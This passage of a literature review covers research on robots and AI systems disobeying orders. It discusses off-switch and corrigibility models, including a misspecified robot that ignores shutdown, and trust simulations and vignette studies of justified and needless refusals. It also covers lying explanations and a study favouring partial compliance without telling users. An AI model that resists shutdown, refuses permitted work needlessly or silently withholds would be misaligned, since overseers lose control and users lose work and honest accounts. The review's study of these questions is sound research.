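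Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The case for obedience is probably stronger than their model suggests, because the simulated person doesn't react to being disobeyed. A real person whose robot kept taking a different route from the one they ordered might start exaggerating their orders or stop using the robot. Either response would degrade the evidence the robot learns from.

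### Letting the person decide

A person with a veto could catch some of these mistakes. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would have reason to allow a veto. In their game, the robot proposes an action and the person can stop it, which reverses the roles in the Intelligent Disobedience Game.

The robot does not know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either permit it or switch the robot off. Any outcome in which the robot is off has a value of 0.

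Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person knows the true value and chooses correctly, waiting for the person to decide is worth 6, because the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not. If the person makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, and if the person errs more often than that, the robot does better to act alone. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good would gain from waiting only if the person erred less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

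The general formula for the robot's incentive to wait is:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the person permits an action worth U, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational. If the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad, Δ is positive, so waiting is better.

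For people who make mistakes, they assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's permission closely tracks the action's value (π′ is the slope of π). In the second term, Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and the full term is what the robot would lose if this happened at random. The second term is larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and the toddler has little idea when to stop it, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

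*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the problem, in which the person first communicates a preference. It also proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from, so designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible.

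The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the robot calculates 54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, even if the person orders it to shut down. The −50 outcome happens in only 5% of cases but lowers the expected result by 2.5, more than the robot can gain in any case.

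This robot, like the one whose model leaves out urgency, is wrong about something it treats as certain. Carey shows that a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown order does much better, with an expected result of 0.9, provided it cannot find a way around the off switch. This supports Slavkovik and colleagues' demand that people be able to override a machine. But a guide robot with a hard-coded override would walk its handler into the road if ordered to.

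### When each side knows something

In the off-switch game, the person has all the relevant information, but a guide robot's handler does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cover both situations. It proves that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision alone.

Most teams fall somewhere in between. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy, which works on 1.0, or modern, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code for each combination, and not running it is worth 0.

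| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission without saying which code it has, the person should agree only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. The best policy without further communication therefore leaves the person out of some decisions, even though the person is perfectly rational and both sides want the same thing.

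If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person would run only the combinations that work, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other side can safely make every decision. In practice, this supports refusals that state the relevant fact, such as "there is a car coming". Partial communication is less dependable. In some of the paper's cases, a limited channel or a better-informed person makes the assistant defer less often.

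Communication also helps only if the human believes it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected that a bracket is failing and the stack will fall. The operator cannot see this from the floor and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The grab has a payoff of 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so the operator expects an average payoff of 49. Asking the operator for a decision reduces the payoff by 100, and an operator who relies on the original estimate will tell the robot to carry on. The robot therefore gains nothing by asking, so it grabs the item and the stack falls.

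If the operator knew that the robot asked only about real hazards, the question alone would justify stopping. With these payoffs, the operator should stop the grab if the chance of a hazard is above about 34%, so if more than two-thirds of the robot's questions were false alarms, the operator would be right to ignore them. The false-alarm rate a team can tolerate depends on how much it loses by stopping needlessly and by going ahead when there is a problem. In the opening example, people should usually heed the AI even though 73% of its refusals are false, because going ahead means a 27% chance of losing 50 minutes.

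Tong's model also explains why the override rate v is not constant. Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents, or the robot can ask even when asking makes the current round worse, so that the operator takes its questions seriously in the next. A false refusal, however, weakens the next refusal.

People may also change an objection instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) used role-play simulations to study AI agents that interrupt a group's discussion to make it reconsider, when collaborators can modify the agent's proposals. The paper argues that common training methods are not reliably optimal under these conditions, and found that a method designed for such interruptions was better at combining group agreement with correct answers. It proposes testing the agents with human groups next.

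### Simulated trust in the EED Gym

None of the models above includes a person who is annoyed by a refusal. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation that does. In their Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, or EED Gym, a robot receives safe and risky commands and has only a noisy estimate of the risk. It has seven possible responses:

- comply
- refuse plainly
- refuse with a neutral explanation
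- refuse with an expression of concern
- refuse and offer a safe alternative
- ask for clarification, which halves the noise in its next estimate
- propose an alternative without refusing

The simulated partners differ in traits such as impatience and tolerance of risk, and their trust changes after every response according to this equation:

new trust = (1 − λ) · old trust + a · safe − b · violation + e · explained

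Each of the last three variables is 1 if its event happened and 0 if not. The constant λ sets how fast trust fades, and a, b and e set how strongly people react.

To choose these constants, Kuzmenko and Shvai ran a vignette study with 54 participants, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. Participants read ten short scenarios in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly risky, such as lifting a crate heavier than the robot's rated capacity. For each scenario, they saw one of three responses at random: the robot complied, refused with an expression of concern, or refused and offered an alternative such as fetching a dolly. On a scale from 1 to 7, mean trust was 2.84 for compliance, 6.11 for the concerned refusal and 6.20 for the refusal with an alternative.

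Kuzmenko and Shvai then used regressions on the ratings to set the constants in the trust equation. They modelled blame in a similar way, as a linear function of the type of response and the level of risk. They describe their use of the blame model inconsistently, including it in the formula for the robot's reward but also stating that it played no part in training.

The study does not provide all the data the simulation needs. Every request in it was risky, so the ratings do not cover false refusals, and the trust equation has no term for them. As a result, a needless refusal with an explanation raises simulated trust as much as a justified one. The participants also never saw a plain refusal or a neutral explanation, so their ratings cannot be used to measure how much difference an explanation makes.

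The target level of trust has a similar weakness. Kuzmenko and Shvai penalised robots when trust strayed too far from 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. That target was the average of all the trust ratings, including the low ratings for compliance. If the study had shown only refusals, the target would have been about 0.86.

The robots learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Some trained with action masking, which removes options such as complying with a high-risk command. Others trained with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training to keep violations within a limit. The stress test used unfamiliar partners and conditions such as noisier risk estimates. "Unsafe" in the table is the percentage of risky commands that the robot obeyed and that then led to a violation.

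| Training | Unsafe | Refusals per episode | Trust | Unsafe under stress | Refusals under stress | Trust under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 14.2 | 0.94 | 9.9% | 27.9 | 0.46 |
| Action masking | 1.3% | 15.6 | 0.99 | 8.3% | 31.2 | 0.58 |
| Lagrangian | 1.5% | 16.9 | 0.97 | 8.9% | 30.1 | 0.46 |

These results show only a modest reduction in unsafe compliance, along with more refusals, although the paper's abstract states that action masking "eliminates unsafe compliance". Obeying a risky command does not always cause a violation, so the robots must have complied with such commands somewhat more often than the percentages indicate.

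The abstract also states that explained refusals help sustain trust, but the trust equation adds a bonus for explaining, so the simulation could hardly have shown otherwise. Kuzmenko and Shvai did not run a version without explained refusals. When they removed clarification and alternatives, the robot became much worse at telling which commands to refuse. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its refusals that were justified with the share of commands needing refusal that it refused, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Unsafe compliance rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. This result is more informative because it concerns what the robot could do about uncertain risks and not just how the simulated partner felt.

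In another comparison, simulated trust was higher for a trained robot than for a simple rule, even though a smaller share of the robot's refusals was justified. The rule, which refused whenever the estimated risk was too high, made 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. The robot made 19.2, 78% of them justified, so needless refusals rose from about one per episode to about four. Simulated trust was 0.26 for the rule and 0.98 for the robot. Some of this difference was warranted, because the robot cut unsafe compliance from 25.8% to 0.5%, but its extra needless refusals did not lower its trust score.

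Researchers can use simulated trust to work out what would follow if people reacted in a particular way. For example, they could add a penalty for false refusals to the EED Gym and see whether action masking still ranked first. If a small penalty changed the ranking of the methods, the penalty would be worth measuring in people. But simulation cannot show whether people react as the equation assumes. The simulated partners also cannot override a refusal, so their trust never turns into reliance, and the simulation in effect sets v to zero.

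In an older model, from *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people become less likely to stop the robot as their trust in it rises, and the robot takes this into account when it plans. The researchers tested whether teams performed better with this robot than with one that ignored trust, using participants who either watched recorded videos online or worked with a real robot in a laboratory. Interventions can be observed, so the model could be shown wrong if people with high trust kept intervening. To simplify the analysis, however, the researchers had the robot succeed every time it tried to pick something up, so every intervention stopped a robot that would have succeeded.

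## Vignette experiments comparing refusal with obedience

A simulated partner reacts to a refusal however its designer chose, so several groups of researchers have studied how people react by describing machines that refuse requests and asking for ratings. These vignette experiments are cheap, and researchers can change what the machine does while keeping the rest of the story the same.

### The warehouse robots

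Gordon Briggs, who with Scheutz designed the robot that refused to walk off a table, has also studied how people judge such refusals. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) asked whether people trust a robot more when it declines an order for a good reason. They expected that people would, but recognized that they might not, because people may expect more obedience from machines than from other people and may find a robot that sometimes refuses hard to predict.

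Sixty unpaid volunteers from two US Navy centres took part, and the analysis included the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks. Most were men, and the average age was about 42. The volunteers read about a remote worker testing two warehouse robots for differences in behaviour. The worker first tells each robot to put a pallet in an empty area, and both do so. The next location is in front of an emergency exit. One robot answers "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other apologises, explains that it "would be violating safety regulations by blocking an emergency exit", and does not place the pallet. Every volunteer read about both robots before rating either.

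The volunteers filled in three established questionnaires for each robot:

- The Multi-Dimensional Model of Trust asks how well 20 attributes fit the robot. Reliability and competence make up a score for performance trust, while ethics, transparency and benevolence make up a score for moral trust.
- The Reliance Intention Scale has ten statements about, for example, how comfortable the person would be with the system's decisions and how closely they would want to monitor it. It records what people expect to do, so it is still a measure of trust rather than reliance.
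- The Trust Perception Scale, in its 14-item version, asks what percentage of the time a description such as "predictable" would hold for the robot, in steps of ten percentage points.

The volunteers also answered a single question about how trustworthy each robot was.

| Measure | Possible scores | Obedient robot | Refusing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Moral trust | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
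| Reliance intention | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| Trust Perception Scale | 11 steps | 8.63 | 9.63 |
| "Trustworthy" (one question) | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

The refusing robot scored higher on every measure, by statistically significant margins. The effect on reliance intention was large, but the refusing robot's score of 4.38 was only just above the scale's midpoint. The volunteers were lukewarm about relying on the refusing robot and leaned against relying on the obedient one.

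Results for individual items were more mixed. The volunteers' wish to have the robot with them on a very hard task was about two points stronger for the refusing robot than for the obedient one on the seven-point scale, but their wish for a good way to monitor the robot's decisions was about the same for both. The refusing robot scored 1.10 points higher on the competence items but only 0.15 points higher on the reliability items.

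On the Trust Perception Scale, the refusing robot had its largest lead, 42 percentage points, on providing appropriate information, and it led by 27 points on providing feedback. These two items account for roughly half of its overall lead. The result is hard to interpret because the robots differed in what they said as well as in what they did. The refusing robot mentioned the exit, while the other said only "Okay". The study needed a third robot that pointed out the exit and then placed the pallet as ordered. Without it, we cannot tell from the ratings whether people valued the refusal or the warning, and assessing Shneiderman's argument for tools requires that comparison.

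### The predictability penalty

The refusing robot scored 22 percentage points lower than the obedient one for performing exactly as instructed and 18 points lower for following directions. Both differences reflect its refusal. It also scored about 8 points lower for being predictable, which Briggs and Wasylyshyn call a predictability penalty.

The evidence for this penalty is weaker than the evidence for the gain in trust. The 55 volunteers disagreed widely about predictability. The standard deviation of the difference was about 39 points, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of 8 could easily be due to chance. However, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Trusting a Disobedient Robot*, had already found a similar penalty in a preliminary experiment. It also found higher overall trust in the refusing robot, and they ran the warehouse study to see whether the result held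 across several questionnaires.

If refusing orders does make a robot less predictable, this matters most for coordination. A worker who cannot tell which orders the robot will carry out has to check on it or leave time for a change of plan. But predictability also depends on what the worker knows. Someone who has learned the fire regulations could predict that the robot will refuse to leave a pallet in front of an exit.

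A similar vignette study by Kuzmenko and Shvai found a much larger gain in trust. Its participants, most of them young and living in Ukraine, rated both kinds of refusal more than three points higher on trust than compliance. That gap is over half the length of the scale, while the gap on the warehouse study's single trustworthiness question was less than a fifth. Perhaps lifting a crate that exceeds the robot's rated capacity is a more obvious mistake than blocking a door. Refusal raised trust in two very different groups of people, but the size of the gain may depend heavily on the story.

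### Refusals on moral grounds

The warehouse worker would presumably withdraw the order on learning about the exit. Other experiments concern moral disputes, which information alone may not settle.

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues wrote a story in which a doctor has told a nurse to make sure a patient takes medicine, but the patient refuses. The nurse, who is either a human or a robot, has information that the medicine is not strictly necessary. In one version the nurse forcibly medicates the patient, and in the other the nurse disobeys the doctor and respects the patient's wishes. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse on ten items, such as whether the nurse's actions were morally right or inhumane, which together measure moral approval. Laakasuo and colleagues also collected trust ratings but did not report them in this paper.

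In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library approved more of nurses who disobeyed the doctor than of nurses who used force. They judged disobedient robots and humans about equally. When the nurse used force, they rated the robot about one point lower than the human on a seven-point scale. Three further experiments also found that people approved less of robots than of humans when the nurse used force.

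Each participant in the nursing experiments read only one version, so the preference for disobedience cannot have come from comparing two robots side by side. The experiments therefore complement the warehouse study. However, Laakasuo and colleagues caution that people might answer differently if asked to choose between the two robots directly.

The nursing story has a different weakness, because the robot can obey the doctor only by using force against the patient's wishes. People may like robots that question orders, or they may just dislike seeing a patient medicated by force. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge both readings. The story also leaves out milder options a nurse could try first, such as going back to the doctor. The researchers interviewed 30 elderly people in residential homes about the forced version, and one, aged 73, pointed out that a human nurse could at least ask the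 doctor what the order meant.

In a later experiment, the story described the nurse as incompetent. People then preferred a human nurse to obey the doctor, but had no such preference for a robot. In another experiment, the patient either died of a sudden illness the next day or stayed in the same condition. People approved less of the nurse if the patient died, whether or not the nurse had obeyed, even though the story did not connect the death to the decision. Real colleagues also find out what happened next, so they could approve less of a sound refusal if a bad outcome followed by chance.

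People may also blame a machine less than a person for disobeying. Laakasuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Malle and colleagues (2019) in which people blamed a military robot less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile strike.

### Trust and moral agreement

People who disagree about what is right are likely to disagree about whether a refusal was justified. According to Briggs and Wasylyshyn's summary, *A Robot's Justifications, but not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust* (Malle and Phillips, 2023) found that raters' trust depended on whether the robot's decision matched their own moral stance.

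Suppose six of the ten staff on a ward think a patient should have a sedative and four think not. If trust simply followed agreement, a robot that declined to give the sedative would gain the trust of four people and lose that of six. The same refusal would get a higher average trust score if more of the staff opposed the sedative, so the score would depend more on the staff's opinions than on the robot.

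A robot can recover some of the trust it loses this way. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, in which robots violated one norm to uphold another. Justifying the action by naming the norms and values behind it restored the robots' perceived trustworthiness more than merely explaining why they had acted, even among people who thought the action was wrong. The paper concludes that people blame the robot for the particular action but credit it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general. A high trust score after a refusal therefore does not mean that people agreed with it.

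### The cost of an unethical teammate

None of these studies involved teams performing a task. *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) did, but it looked at the opposite kind of behaviour. Forty teams, each of two people and an autonomous teammate, completed three missions in a simulated task. During each mission, the teammate did something ethical or unethical, then issued an apology or a denial.

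Teams with an unethical teammate trusted it and the team as a whole less, and neither apologies nor denials restored that trust effectively. But their scores were no worse, and their times were shorter. Trust and performance measures could therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the teammate harmed or helped the team.

A performance score includes only the harms its designers chose to count. If a warehouse scored its robots only on pallets placed, the robot that blocked the emergency exit would score twice as high as the one that refused.

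Schelble and colleagues compared ethical with unethical actions rather than refusal with obedience, so their results support refusal only indirectly. A teammate that carries out an improper request might lose trust in the same way, or it might lose less because the person who made the request would share the blame.

Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) tracked trust over time in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, a related experiment in which a person secretly played the AI in a three-member team. The AI's unethical actions affected nearly all the measures of trust, but by the third mission trust in the AI had returned to its level after the first. This is a limited recovery, because participants first rated their trust after the AI had already acted once. Participants' trust in their teammates was not significantly related to their own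 performance.

In the first study of *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people read about an AI teammate that recommended various actions. Their trust in it depended on whether a recommendation violated an ethical principle, but not on the kind of violation.

### From readers to teammates

In the vignette experiments, Navy employees, young Ukrainians and Finnish library visitors all rated robots that refused with good reason higher than robots whose obedience was dangerous or coercive. These results contradict the objection that people dislike every machine that refuses.

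Concluding that a refusing robot would be trusted at work is a much bigger step. Briggs and Wasylyshyn chose the warehouse story to represent situations in which the robot knows something that the person giving the order does not. But their readers also knew where the exit was, because the story included its location. The worker in the story may have to rely on the robot's claim. If the worker believed that the exit was at the other end of the building, a correct refusal would look like a navigation error and could lower trust. Researchers could test this by giving some readers only the information the worker has.

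Readers also saw both robots, in a story about a worker looking for differences between them. An operator normally works with one robot and does not see what another would have done. If the robot refuses, the operator still has to find a place for the pallet and sees no evidence that the refusal prevented an accident. If it obeys, the job is finished, and the operator may not learn about the blocked exit until someone needs to use it. Seeing both robots may therefore have made readers view the refusing robot more favorably than the people working with it would.

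The refusal also had no consequences for the readers, who did not have to find another place for the pallet or explain a delay to a supervisor. People answering a questionnaire about an imaginary warehouse face little of the uncertainty or vulnerability that trust involves. Briggs and Wasylyshyn call for experiments in which people have more at stake, and for measures of whether people actually choose to rely on the robot.

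The most important gap concerns mistaken refusals. The warehouse robot correctly refused one order. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that the extra trust may be "precarious", and that people might trust a robot less than one that always obeyed if it missed hazards or refused needlessly. People might then abandon an AI teammate that saves time overall, even counting its needless refusals.

A longer story could test this without a real robot. Readers might follow a robot through 40 orders, one of which would block an exit, and then rate it. Depending on the version they read, the robot would refuse only that order, refuse it along with four harmless ones, or refuse the four harmless ones and block the exit. Briggs and Wasylyshyn wrote in 2025 that they were collecting data on imperfect refusals, but they do not appear to have published the results. Their next study, *Beyond Justification* (2026),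 is about refusals that add constructive elaborations.

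## Experiments on how a refusal is worded and explained

The warehouse robot that refused to block an emergency exit also apologised and cited a safety regulation, so some of its high ratings may have been due to how it refused. Other studies have varied how a machine words its refusal of the same request. Most participants in these studies watched or read about a scripted request, and nearly all the results are ratings.

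### Face threat

Much of this work starts from politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in 1987. They use "face" for the public self-image that everyone wants to protect. Negative face is the wish to act without impositions, and positive face is the wish for other people to approve of who one is and what one wants. An order threatens the recipient's negative face, while a refusal threatens the positive face of the person who gave the order, particularly if the objection is moral, because a moral objection implies that they wanted something they should not have. The threat also depends on how much power each side has, how well they know each other and how much the speaker is asking.

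Suppose a nurse asks a robot to fetch a painkiller an hour too early. The robot can correct the mistake without embarrassing anyone by saying, "The next dose is due at four." If it instead says, "You should know better than to ask for that," it is still refusing the request, but it is also accusing the nurse, which does more damage if the patient is listening.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, argue that the face threat in a robot's refusal should be proportional to the severity of the violation. A robot that scolds people over minor violations will lose their goodwill, while one that is too gentle about a serious violation may seem to condone it.

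One experiment used videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaches two students to play Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other makes an improper request. The student asks either for a hint about how to win, which is the mild case, or for Pepper to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet, which is the serious case. Pepper replies with either a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!").

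The analysis covered 58 people recruited online, who each watched all four combinations. They rated Pepper's harshness from 0 (not harsh enough) to 100 (too harsh), with 50 as the ideal. The table gives the verdict for each combination and a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit that verdict than its opposite. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is inconclusive.

| Request | Pointed question | Rebuke |
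|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right (1.4) | Too harsh (about 89,000) |
| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough (2.7) | About right (3.0) |

The verdicts follow the predicted pattern, but the result is clear only for the rebuke over the hint, which was also the only combination that made Pepper clearly less likeable. The experiment is therefore good evidence against scolding people for minor faults, but weak evidence that serious faults call for harsh words. Jackson and colleagues accordingly advise designers to err on the side of less face threat.

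Which reply Pepper gave did not change how wrong people thought the request was, or whether they thought the robot should comply. This is reassuring, because earlier studies had found that a robot's questions could make a violation seem more acceptable. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this did not happen here because neither reply implied any willingness to help. "Are you sure that you should be asking me?" is phrased as a question, but it does not sound as if the robot is about to look for the wallet, as "Which wallet?" would.

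However, the participants had not asked for anything themselves. A refusal threatens the face of the person who made the request, and an onlooker may enjoy a rebuke that would humiliate that person.

### Direct wording and power

People soften criticism in many ways, some of which may sound odd from a robot. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) repeated a laboratory experiment on this question with 200 people online, after the original had involved only 31 university students. In the videos, Sam and Riley build circuits with a robot that explains the steps, keeps score and gives out the codes they need to collect their pay. While Sam is out of the room, Riley makes a request that involves tampering with the pay codes, cheating on the task, bullying Sam or playing a prank.

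The robot objects in one of four styles:

- blunt, with its disapproval stated openly
- formal, which is also direct but adds apologies and refers to rules
- friendly, with informal language, terms of endearment and appeals to belonging to the group
- hinting, with generalisations and understatements that leave the criticism implicit

Each participant saw every style and every kind of request once. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In the last column, 4 means the reply matched how wrong the request was, and lower numbers mean it was too polite.

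| Style | Appropriate | Likely to be effective | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.76 | 5.17 | 3.75 |
| Formal | 6.14 | 5.13 | 2.90 |
| Friendly | 5.24 | 4.63 | 3.39 |
| Hinting | 5.14 | 4.05 | 3.35 |

Participants considered the direct styles more appropriate and more likely to work than the indirect ones. They rated the formal style the most appropriate, even though they also rated it the most polite. People may not mind if a robot is somewhat more polite than the offender deserves.

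Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot adjusts its severity to the violation but always speaks directly. They found strong support for speaking directly. On adjusting severity, they found no pairings of style and violation that seemed better matched than others, and they concluded that their results did not support strict proportionality.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The scale runs from too polite to too harsh, so it can show whether people want a reply's harshness to fit the request, even without special pairings. Replies to the pay-code request averaged 2.83, well toward too polite, while replies to the prank averaged 3.88, close to a match. People evidently wanted sterner words for the pay-code request, the worse of the two, as Jackson and colleagues' participants did. But nothing in the experiment suggests that better-matched replies seemed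 more effective.

The paper also describes indirect wording as uncanny, based on a few written comments. Only five participants discussed the robot's choice of words, and ratings of naturalness hardly differed between the styles.

Mott and colleagues also asked participants what else they would want to know before judging such a robot in a real workplace. Seventeen mentioned its ability to enforce its designers' norms, and 16 asked whether the organisation had given it authority over the workers. About 15 were concerned about its creators' values and biases. About 20 asked about the data it collected, and one wanted to know whether it would "report inappropriate behaviour to anyone else". These are sensible questions about a robot that keeps score and controls access to people's pay.

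Mott and colleagues suggest that whether a reply is proportionate may depend on the robot's power over the offender as well as on its words. Jackson and colleagues' participants saw the robot Pepper and the student as near equals, with the student slightly in charge. "I'm sorry, that is against the rules" might be a mild reply from Pepper, but it could frighten a worker whose manager reads the robot's logs. Mott and colleagues conclude that designers should deal with surveillance and power before phrasing. They add that a robot that watches and remembers people closely enough to catch violations may do more harm than its objections do good.

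### Moral reasons and inability

A robot can have more than one reason to refuse. In an example from *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), Alice tells a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess his computer password. Helping her would be wrong, and the robot's arms are also too weak to carry the backpack. If the robot mentions only its weak arms, it implies that a stronger robot would help, but if it says only that helping would be wrong, Alice may conclude that it can carry backpacks.

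Hanson and colleagues asked 97 Americans which reasons a robot should give. In their videos, someone tells a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The researchers had told participants that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. For each of three requests, participants heard four replies and chose the one they preferred.

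| Reply | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| "I cannot do that," with no reason | 20 |
| Inability only | 13 |
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Both reasons | 126 |

About 89% of the choices included the moral reason, with nearly as high a share for the empty cup (87%) as for the hot coffee (93%). Participants split almost evenly over whether the refusal should also mention the robot's inability. Those who left it out often felt it weakened the moral point. One wrote that the robot's ability to throw things "should not be the decisive factor". Those who wanted it included thought it would discourage people from asking again, or that users should know the robot's limits.

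Mentioning the inability was probably less useful here than it would be at work, because participants already knew what the robot could do. The two reasons also lead to different next steps. A colleague who hears that a box is too heavy for the robot will look for a trolley, but should leave the box alone if told that it contains someone else's medicine. An AI assistant that objects to a phishing campaign but says only that it cannot send email implies that the user should find another mail program.

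All nine requests were also clearly improper. Even when the cup was empty, participants rated the request 4.73 out of 7 for wrongness. Their preference for a moral reason may not extend to requests that reasonable people would defend, because a robot that calls such a request wrong is taking a side.

### Explaining disobedience and explaining a lie

In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024), 156 people responded online to scenarios in which a human or AI teammate explained its questionable behaviour. Explanations raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed orders but lowered trust in one that had lied. Participants' gender and ethical outlook also affected their views.

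The difference probably comes from what people would have assumed without the explanation. When a robot does not carry out an order, it may have broken down, misheard or had a good reason. An explanation such as "the corridor is flooded" rules out the first two. When a robot says something false, the kindest assumption is that it made a mistake. If it then explains that it said the corridor was clear to avoid alarming anyone, people can no longer assume a mistake, because the explanation shows that the robot knew the truth.

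The explanations also lead to different expectations. Workers can predict the robot's next refusal if they learn that it avoids flooded corridors. If they learn instead that it lies to keep people calm, they can no longer rely on any of its reassurances, and the explanation itself may be another lie meant to calm them.

A machine that gives a false reason for refusing both disobeys and lies. For example, a robot might object to an order on moral grounds but say its arms are too weak. People will stop accepting that reason if they see the robot lift something heavier, but they may not notice the lie. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's minds about misinformation more often than honest ones did. If the same is true of refusals, designers who choose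 the wording people accept most readily could end up choosing false reasons.

True explanations do not always help either. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) examined software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It found no clear benefit from explaining the agents' behaviour, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. It also found some evidence that people preferred contrastive explanations, which address why the agent did one thing rather than another. This suggests that an agent should answer the question the person is likely to have. A worker whose robot has put a pallet by the loading door wants to know why the robot did not put it by the exit, and does not need the robot's whole chain of reasoning.

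### How chatbots decline

Refusals by chatbots raise the same issues of face. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language chatbots use to refuse "unsafe" requests and found that they begin apologetically but still tend to raise the interpersonal stakes. The apology softens the refusal, but the refusal still implies that a person who asked an innocent question is under suspicion.

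*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of refusal styles. It reports two studies, one on requests a model was technically unable to fulfil and one on requests its policies ruled out. Participants found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated a "diverting" denial.

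Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, then ran a larger experiment in which 480 people rated 3,840 pairs of questions and answers. The researchers gave participants a motive for asking each neutral question. For example, participants asked how companies prevent network intrusions, either as an IT specialist protecting an employer or as someone planning to break in. GPT-4o had written the answers in advance.

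Each question received full compliance or one of four other replies:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection, which declined the request but offered related information
- partial compliance, which gave general information without stating that it was withholding anything

The table shows how far each reply's ratings differed from those for full compliance, on seven-point scales.

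| Reply | Seemed to comply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −4.18 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.39 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −3.13 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.34 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance raised frustration and lowered satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to combine safety with a good user experience.

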